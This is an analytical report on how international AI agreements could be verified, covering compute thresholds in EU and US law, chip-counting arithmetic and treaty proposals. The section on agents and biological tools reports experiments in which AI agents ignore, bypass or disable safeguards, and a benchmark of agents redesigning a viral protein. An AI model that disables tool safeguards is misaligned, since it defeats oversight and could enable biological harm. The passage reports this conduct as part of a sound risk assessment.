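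Large training runs are the most disputed case. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places them between missiles in silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology, which is not. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation that needs a lot of power and cooling, but the same cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix rates high-performance computers low on distinguishability and high on integration, which would put them in the dead zone if they counted as weapons.

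How much inspectors would need to know depends on what an agreement forbids. If it banned the training of military models, they would have to know what each model was for. If it limited the size of training runs, much as the interwar naval treaties limited the tonnage of warships, they would need to know only how much computation a developer had used. Inspectors could therefore check a compute threshold less intrusively, although inspections would still risk exposing secrets.

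This advantage may not last. Daley points out that a developer could spread a training run across several firms or countries, or use a method that needs less computation to reach the same capability. Reasoning models can also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Daley therefore treats training compute as a warning sign, not as a measure of what a model can do.

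Biological design tools pose a difficulty because the same software can help design a medicine or a toxin. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone but chemical technology under the detection constraint, even though they rate both as hard to distinguish, rare in armed forces and common in industry. States accepted intrusive inspections of chemical plants once industry had secured limits that protected its trade secrets. If biological tools resemble chemical plants in this respect, the prospects for inspecting them are better than the label "dead zone" implies. However, a tool that anyone can download may be running anywhere, which makes it harder to inspect than a plant at a known location.

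Cyber capability fits the dead zone best. Both defenders and attackers can use a model that can break into networks, and switching between the two uses takes no time. A rival would probably need access to some of a government's most closely guarded intelligence work to find out what it planned to do with such a model. Vaynman and Volpe found that states had considered limits on cyber weapons but had never agreed on any.

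Most sector systems are easier to check. Software that reads chest scans has an obvious purpose and little military value, and national regulators already examine it. It arguably falls outside the theory, because no state needs a rival to have less of it. But some narrow systems are closer to weapons. Vaynman and Volpe moved drones from the disclosure constraint to the dead zone from 2006 onwards, as civilian and military models became harder to tell apart. Software that steers vehicles might shift in the same way.

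### Better monitoring and better spying

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), also by Vaynman, argues that technology that lets states see more can make agreements more or less likely, depending on where it is. Small satellites make agreements more likely, because they observe a country from outside and would be there with or without a treaty. AI that analyses information from inspections makes agreements less likely on balance, because the inspected state cannot easily tell what a rival's secret algorithms will extract from the data.

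The inspected state needs "demonstrable control" over what others collect. It can decide where a human inspector goes, but not where the inspector looks or what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera gives the state more control, since both sides can agree on the camera's direction and resolution.

Daley applies this to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Even summary records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing supply is. A rival could combine these records with satellite images, hiring patterns and power consumption. It could also store them until it had better AI to analyse them, so the inspected state has to consider what its data might reveal years later.

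Daley's answer is a requirement called "filterability". Inspectors should be able to separate the fact they need, such as whether a run exceeded the threshold, from everything else they might learn. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides later agreed on narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Researchers have since worked on similar methods for nuclear warheads, including "zero-knowledge" checks that confirm two objects are the same without revealing their design.

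Nobody has yet shown that frontier AI can be verified without giving away secrets. Daley cites research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but a hostile government would have far more resources and other sources of information, including its own spies and satellites, which no inspection agreement would filter.

Filtering also leaves some doubt about compliance, and governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, though neither number was based on seismology. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The treaty the two countries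 signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Daley fears that these problems will make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI could speed up this cycle by making both the inferences and the methods of evasion more powerful.

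This loop is plausible but not inevitable, since the missile talks of the 1980s ended with less intrusive inspections than they began with. Daley proposes that the two sides test verification methods together before they fix their positions. An international group of scientists did this with methods for detecting nuclear tests, but it took two decades. Joint testing would also help only if both governments wanted warning of each other's progress, and a state confident of a lasting lead might not.

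### What happens when a state cheats

Under past agreements, inspectors were often not the first to discover a violation. According to the case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies*, an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed the breach. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people, but its scale stayed hidden until defectors revealed it. Iraq's hidden biological programme came to light after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. An AI agreement might therefore benefit from protecting employees who report violations, although no government can count on someone coming forward in time.

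Strong inspection powers do not guarantee enforcement either. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request an inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, and the target cannot refuse. But Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013. The organisation that oversees the convention suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia used its UN Security Council veto to protect Syria. The IAEA also depends on the Security Council to punish violations. Relying on the Council would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement between the United States and China, because both have a veto.

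An agreement can also collapse because of an unrelated dispute. Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022 and suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but they could no longer properly check each other's compliance. The treaty, which expired on 5 February 2026, was the last binding transparency arrangement covering the two countries' strategic nuclear forces (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

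Decision rules matter more when the technology changes quickly. The Wassenaar Arrangement needs every member's consent to update its list of controlled goods, and Russia has used this rule to block changes. A compute threshold would probably need more frequent updates than a list of weapons parts, so requiring unanimous consent could soon make the threshold useless.

AI also leaves less time to respond. The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1973, but the first defector did not reveal it until 1989. A developer can copy a finished model almost immediately, so a violation that inspectors discover after training may be impossible to reverse. Daley therefore argues for checks during training and for penalties agreed in advance, such as closer inspections or lost access to each other's markets.

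## Where the lines between kinds of AI are drawn

Inspectors can check compliance with an agreement only if it specifies which models it covers. Draft AI treaties contain tests for this, but laws already in force better show how such tests work in practice. Most of these laws start from training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

### Legal thresholds in Europe and the United States

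The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers could dispute that wording, so the European Commission added a number. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much computation. The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. It raised the figure because its examples of smaller models came from universities and non-profit groups that had built them only for research.

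The guidelines are not legally binding, and they allow exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP would pass the numerical test because transcripts are text, but it would not be general-purpose if it only did transcription well. A smaller model with unusually broad abilities could still count as general-purpose.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. This class is meant for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and training computation is only an indicator of capability. The Commission can therefore add an equally capable model that falls below the threshold. A developer can also try to show that its model is not that capable, but it cannot get the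 model excluded by citing the model's safeguards.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. The law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All developers of such models must publish basic information about them and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures, according to the law firm Cooley's guide, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, so these thresholds may not last.

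The US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set others. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His own order of June 2026 contains no compute threshold and relies on a classified test of models' cyber capabilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

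| Rule | Test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text (indicative) | Applies since 2 August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation by the Commission | Same dates |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
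| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same figures as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US order of 2023 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if trained primarily on biological sequences | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| US order of 2026 | Classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | Signed on 2 June 2026; participation is voluntary |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

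A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall into the EU's strictest class for general-purpose models but would not count as a frontier model in California. A company that sells in both places can follow the stricter rule. Treaty negotiators would have to agree on a single number, and each government might prefer one that left out its own companies' models.

### Why the 2023 order needed two numbers

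The 2023 order gave no reason for its two compute thresholds, but a single threshold would have worked badly wherever the government put it. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed every known biology model, since none had used even a tenth of that by mid-2025. A threshold of 10^23 would have covered language models with about a billion parameters, which are far behind the frontier.

Training computation is a useful guide to ability only among models trained on similar data. A language model trains on text about law, cooking and football as well as biology, while a genome model trains only on biological sequences. The same amount of computation may therefore produce much more biological ability in the genome model.

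The order also required owners to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about 12 days to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 17 minutes to reach 10^23. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, but the comparison suggests that monitoring large data centres would reveal little about biological models.

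The 10^23 threshold also has nearly opposite effects in the two systems. In the EU, it marks where general-purpose models begin, but a genome model would normally fall outside that class because it generates neither language nor images. The American order used the same threshold specifically to cover genome models.

A developer can apply a test based on training data before training starts, and the test can single out a dangerous field without burdening everyone else. However, the word "primarily" left a gap in the order. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of it on biological sequences, would have escaped both tests even though it used ten times the biological threshold on such data. Outsiders would also find it hard to check the proportion of biological data, because developers rarely want to reveal their training data.

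### Testing purpose, size or ability instead

Some tests depend on what a model is for. The Commission's guidelines exclude a model trained only to play chess or predict the weather, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP, as long as it can do nothing else well. This excludes many harmless systems, but narrowness would be a poor test of danger, because a model that designs toxins may be just as narrow as one that plays chess. The developer's stated purpose is even less reliable, since users can put a dual-use model to a different purpose.

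The size of the developer is easier to establish. Companies already report their revenue, and a revenue test keeps the heaviest duties away from start-ups and universities. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, December 2026) describes an American accord that is simpler to apply because it binds the companies that signed it. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, among other things, to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the month.

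A revenue test fails when a small organisation builds a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further laws. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so it can miss a fast-growing company. It would be especially weak in a treaty, because a government laboratory may have no revenue. New York's original law instead covered developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computation. A spending test would suit a state laboratory better, but other governments would have to find out how much the laboratory had spent.

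Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments worry about. They can identify a dangerous model however cheaply its developer trained it. Under the 2026 American order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough in cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a licensing requirement.

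The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Secrecy is a further problem, because other states could hardly adopt a threshold that they are not allowed to see. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026). Some secrecy is sensible, since a published cyber test might help attackers or allow developers to train their models for it.

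A capability test also has to wait until the model has been built. Training compute can be estimated earlier, because developers plan their computing budgets in advance. The EU therefore expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable measure at present.

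The EU's combination seems the most promising template for an international agreement. It uses an easily measured number to decide which developers must report their models, then lets the Commission correct mistakes using evidence about capabilities. The Commission can impose these corrections on companies, but no comparable authority exists between states. A treaty would also have to settle who could move a model into or out of the class.

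### How thresholds age

As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability. Suppose that this amount halves every h months. An ability that takes C₀ FLOP today will then take

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

after t months. The amount falls to a tenth after h × log₂10 months, or about 3.3 halvings. If h is 8, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP takes only 10^25 after about 27 months.

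The true rate is uncertain and probably differs between abilities, so the table compares three assumed rates.

| Halving time | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13 months | 3.3 years |
| 8 months | 27 months | 6.6 years |
| 12 months | 40 months | 10 years |

Legislation is slow compared with these rates. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not use fines to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until two years later. If the compute needed for an ability halves every 8 months, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would have taken about 1.3 × 10^24 by then, well below the threshold.

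This is an argument for lowering thresholds over time, but there is also an argument for raising them. As developers spend more on training, a fixed threshold covers more models, including many no longer near the frontier.

Whether a threshold should rise over time depends on its purpose. If a law is meant to cover the most advanced models, its threshold should rise as those models advance. The EU's systemic-risk class works this way, since the Commission says it does not refer to a fixed level of capability. California has a similar aim. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions so that they still apply to frontier models.

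An agreement to prevent catastrophes needs a threshold set at a fixed level of danger instead. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become safer when a better model overtook it. It would probably become a bigger problem, because more developers could build one like it. A threshold that rose with the frontier would exempt these models just as they spread.

An agreement with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might cover a handful of companies, but lowering it to 10^24 would cover many more, most of them with harmless models. California's reviewers must consider how easily developers can tell in advance whether a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both questions would matter at least as much in an agreement between rival states.

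### Distillation and computation at the time of use

A developer can also get around a compute threshold by distillation, which means using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Training the smaller model takes much less compute because it builds on the larger model's training.

According to JD Supra, New York's original RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. In March 2026, the legislature dropped this clause, along with a requirement that other frontier models cost more than $100 million, which brought the definition closer to California's. A single definition is easier for companies to follow, but this one leaves a larger loophole for distilled models than New York's original did.

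The EU closes part of the gap. If a developer distils its own model, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is more than 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This threshold spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for their customers from those duties, but removing a model's safeguards may take far less compute.

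Training compute also leaves out computation used after training, such as the longer reasoning that Daley points to, running many copies of a model, or letting it try a task repeatedly. The same model may therefore be safe when used by someone with little money but dangerous when used by a government with a data centre. Evaluators can allow for this in a capability test, but they have to decide how much computation to give the model.

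### General-purpose models that operate specialised tools

All these tests classify one model at a time, but AI agents increasingly combine several models. An agent is a general-purpose model that can plan, use software and carry out a series of steps by itself. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, argues that an agent and a biological tool can together create risks that neither shows when tested alone.

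The brief identifies two main risks. AI agents may help people without specialist training choose biological tools, prepare the inputs and interpret the results. They may also help experts design more dangerous biological agents than they otherwise could. The first risk requires no advance in biology, because the AI agent only has to make existing tools easier to use.

Safeguards inside a tool may not help much. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It also expects that agents may become able to imitate a restricted tool using published papers and open-source software, which would weaken access rules for biological tools. Its brief is preliminary and draws on expert opinion and other groups' research, so it is better evidence of developers' concerns than of the size of the danger.

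In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, present a benchmark that tests whether agents can use biological AI models to redesign a viral protein. It has one planning task and eight practical ones, such as finding data, choosing a tool, operating it and selecting the best designs. Each agent attempted every task ten times and received scores from 0 to 1. All the work was on computers, and Cai and colleagues withheld the name of the virus and the property the agents had to change.

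Seven of the 15 models tested refused every task. Of the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, with perfect scores on four of the practical tasks in all ten attempts. They did much worse at working out a biological strategy, averaging only 0.2 and 0.3. The models therefore seem better at using the tools than at deciding what to do with them. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

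Eleven human experts tried three of the tasks without help from AI.

| Task | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Operating a design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The planning result needs some caution because the experts had one hour and the score rewarded completeness, which favours a model that can write a long plan in minutes. The result for operating a design tool is harder to dismiss, because the experts had four hours and the better model only matched them.

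Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to complete each of the eight practical tasks perfectly at least once. Multiplying its success rates gives about a 3% chance that it would get them all right in a single run. If it could try each task ten times and recognise a correct answer, the chance would rise to about 94%. Recognising a correct answer may be the hardest part, and ten attempts per task are too few for precise estimates. Still, the calculation illustrates how much extra computation at the time of use could improve results without any change to the model.

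The refusals expose a weakness in capability tests. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the tasks, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused them all, presumably because of stronger safeguards, so the newer model's underlying ability is unknown. A government that classified models by such scores might put the more capable model in the safer class. That classification would be wrong if someone stole the model's weights and removed the safeguards. The EU avoids this mistake by not accepting safeguards as grounds for exclusion.

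The four open-weight models scored lower on most tasks, partly because two of them, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, often stopped before using any tools. When Cai and colleagues left out those runs, both models scored above 0.95 at operating the design tool. Better software around the model might therefore remove much of the gap.

These results make it hard to write separate agreements for frontier models and biological tools. An agreement on frontier models might require tests of the agent alone, while one on biological tools might ignore the agent because it is not a biological model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the two together and monitoring what agents do with tools, as well as what they write to users. Developers can do this only for models they host. For open-weight models, the brief's more useful recommendation is to screen DNA orders, because a DNA company can check a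 sequence without knowing which kind of AI designed it. In recent tests, updated screening software detected some dangerous sequences that AI had reformulated or customers had split into fragments, but the software will have to keep improving as design tools do.

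## Limits on training frontier models

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a large building to house them and as much electricity as a small town uses. Outsiders can count chips and see large buildings, so frontier training is the AI activity best suited to a limit that states can verify.

Inspectors would also have few places to watch. About a dozen developers have trained models with more than 10^25 operations, and even fewer companies make the chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Inspectors could therefore track nearly every new AI chip from a handful of factories.

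Besides tracking new chips, inspectors would have to make sure that known chips were not doing forbidden work, and find any hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden chips become the weak point as a limit gets stricter, because smaller data centres are harder to find. They reach this conclusion even though Barten supports an AI treaty and has co-written a proposal for one.

### From operations to chips and megawatts

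The computation in a training run is the number of chips N, multiplied by the useful operations s that each chip does per second and by the time t in seconds. The number of chips that a run of C operations needs is therefore

N = C / (s × t)

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a standard unit, can do at most about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip then does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt (kW) per chip.

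The table applies these figures to thresholds in existing laws and in two proposals for an international agreement. One is *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The other, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI is a non-profit organisation that considers superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, a threat to human survival.

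| Training compute | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | Where the number appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | Ban in *Keep the Future Human* |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | Frontier models in California and New York |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Systemic risk in the EU |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 290 kW | Ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 29 kW | General-purpose models in the EU |
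| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 3 kW | Monitoring in the draft by Scher and colleagues |

A training run of 10^26 operations needs a large industrial site, while a run of 10^23 needs about as much power as ten electric kettles, and nobody could detect it from outside the building.

Newer chips do more work per watt. If a current chip does five times as much useful work as an H100 for twice the power, a 100-day run of 10^26 operations would take about 5,800 chips and 12 MW, and a 100-day run of 10^23 would take six chips and 12 kW. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. A 10 MW data centre would need about 290 days for 10^26 operations with H100s, or about 116 days with the faster chips.

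The 10 MW figure matters because satellites seem to become unreliable below it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The clearest sign is the cooling equipment. A building of 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 H100s, but it needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. But the 10 MW figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

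### From declaration to breach

The MIRI draft describes in detail how a limit would be verified. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type and, where possible, serial numbers. Owners would keep their chips but would have to house them in facilities open to inspection, and states would give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

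A developer planning a training run of more than 10^22 operations would have to report it in advance, along with its code, data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and the use of more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

The reporting threshold is so low that sixteen H100s could reach it in about a week using a faster, less precise form of arithmetic. Inspectors would therefore have to approve projects at universities and small firms, not only at the dozen frontier developers. They would also see each developer's methods, so verification would conflict with secrecy much more than if they only counted operations.

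To check a report, inspectors could first compare the computation it declares with the cluster's capacity. A cluster of 29,000 H100s can do about 10^26 operations in 100 days. If its owner reports one run of 10^24 operations in that time, the other 99% of the capacity must have been used for something else, such as answering customers' questions. Inspectors could check the owner's account of that use by installing cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning part of a declared job to see whether the result matches.

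Slowing the connections between chips could also make forbidden training harder. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but could not easily train a large model. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues hope that monitoring devices built into chips will eventually replace most inspectors, but expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop.

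A state that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each state would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. In a dispute, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Penalties could include closer monitoring, the surrender of chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or attack the data centre, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

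The weakest part of this design is the council that runs it. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Either could therefore block a finding that it had cheated, or an inspection on its own territory, which members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot do. The other would then have to choose between accepting the breach, resuming its own training and attacking a nuclear power. Neither government seems likely to promise in advance not to retaliate against an attack on its soil. A refused inspection would still be a useful warning, since both countries would keep their own intelligence services and could draw their own conclusions.

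### What the proposals cap and exempt

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic agreement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would subject every model above its threshold to an audit instead of a ban. Government bodies such as Britain's AISI would conduct the audits during training, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause.

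| | Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | MIRI draft of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Safety institutes set and revise it | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 |
| Above the threshold | Audits, with a pause if the risk is unacceptable | No training without an exemption |
| Narrow systems | Outside its scope, which is general-purpose AI | Exemptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses judged safe |
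| Military models | Ideally covered | Covered, with less intrusive checks at sensitive sites |
| Who must join | The United States and China | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible |

The conditional treaty would burden developers less, because they could continue if they passed the audits, but the auditors' job would be harder. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's own view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. An institute may also get deep access only to models from its own country, so the United States and China would each have to rely on the other's auditors to stop the other's companies. Rivals can more easily agree on how many operations a developer used than on how much risk is acceptable.

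Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a limit on the computation used in training and a new international agency that could lower the limit as training methods improved. Chips would report their use directly to the agency. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Aguirre would ban training runs above 10^27 operations and require licences for those above 10^25.

Other proposed thresholds are even lower. Scholefield and colleagues list one from 2023 at 10^21 operations, which a single H100 could do in a month. The proposals range from 10^21 to 10^27, a factor of a million, although the lowest figures are for regulation rather than a ban. They vary partly because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their proposed ban at 10^24, somewhat below the amount used for some near-frontier models of 2025, to allow for better training methods.

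An exemption for narrow systems matters more when the threshold is lower. Few narrow systems come near 10^26 operations, but at 10^22 the MIRI draft would require inspectors to approve many harmless scientific models unless they were exempt. The draft's technical body could exempt whole fields, even from the ban, and the draft encourages research in areas such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. However, an exemption for drug discovery could let through a biological design tool that also helps design toxins. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, so a separate agreement would have to deal with that danger.

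Both the MIRI draft and the conditional treaty need the United States and China, but the chip supply chain gives other places influence too. Aguirre's negotiations would include every country that can manufacture advanced chips. Taiwan is the difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear safeguards as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

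### Would rivals accept a limit?

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks China is "very unlikely to join a global agreement". The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him telling OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own if they thought their models were dangerous enough.

Sacks's own estimate of the American lead makes this advice hard to follow. In June, Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quoted him as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". If regulation could lose that lead, a voluntary slowdown could too. The accord that American AI companies signed at the White House does not solve the problem, because it has no legal force. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless.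 But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the accord states what each company "should" do and does not change the commercial reasons to keep going.

Sacks may still be right about China. A limit near the current frontier would constrain American companies most, which China might welcome, but it could also keep China in second place. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, China might be more willing to accept an American offer now than after several more years of competition.

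Distrust alone need not prevent a deal. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint makes sense for each side if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Arms control has worked on this basis before. Such an agreement depends on verification, which sceptics doubt is possible at all. The chip counts suggest that whether it is possible depends on where the limit is set. Inspectors with access to declared data centres could probably check a limit of 10^26 operations, but a limit of 10^24 would be much harder to check.

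A more basic objection is that the leader would give up too much. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI "wins", and a country that expected lasting dominance would have little reason to accept a limit. Rendall and colleagues reply that a leader that keeps racing might be overtaken, might be attacked by a rival that fears falling hopelessly behind, or might win and then lose control of the system it built. They also cite analysts who doubt that a lead would be decisive, because spies could steal the advance or a nuclear power could find countermeasures.

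This reply will not persuade a leader who thinks that the lead is secure and the technology controllable. Belief in a decisive lead also makes an agreement harder to verify, because in Coe and Vaynman's model the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises with the value of what the cheater could win.

According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would like a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little, but he considers this harder to achieve than an agreement to test models before release or a ban on uses such as making biological weapons.

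A speed limit would probably be easier to accept than a ban on large training runs but harder to check. Inspectors would need to know how much computation went into new models and also what existing models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to monitor. They could largely set this problem aside in 2025 because models did not yet seem able to speed up AI research much. Rendall and colleagues now describe coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. A cap on training compute would not restrict that work, so it would probably slow progress less today than when MIRI wrote its draft.

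### Hidden and scattered chips

The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and public sources link 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. One cheater with a million chips as fast as H100s in a single network could do 10^26 operations in three days, but the missing chips are far more likely to belong to many owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, which could do 10^26 operations in 290 days at the smaller size or 29 days at the larger.

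*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking AI chips rather than searching for data centres, because finding rogue data centres looks difficult. Tracking should work well for new chips. For those already sold, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and reports from employees. AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years, so a hidden stock would gradually lose its value if nobody could add to it.

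Better training methods make limits on computation less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that now takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days would take fewer than 10,000 after one year and about 1,100 after three. A single discovery could have a similar effect suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two average years of progress.

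This is why the MIRI draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. This ban is the most intrusive part of the proposal. States would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that intelligence services could plausibly track them. However, a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method unnoticed. Scher and colleagues admit that such powers could help authoritarian governments, but they think an unrestricted race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

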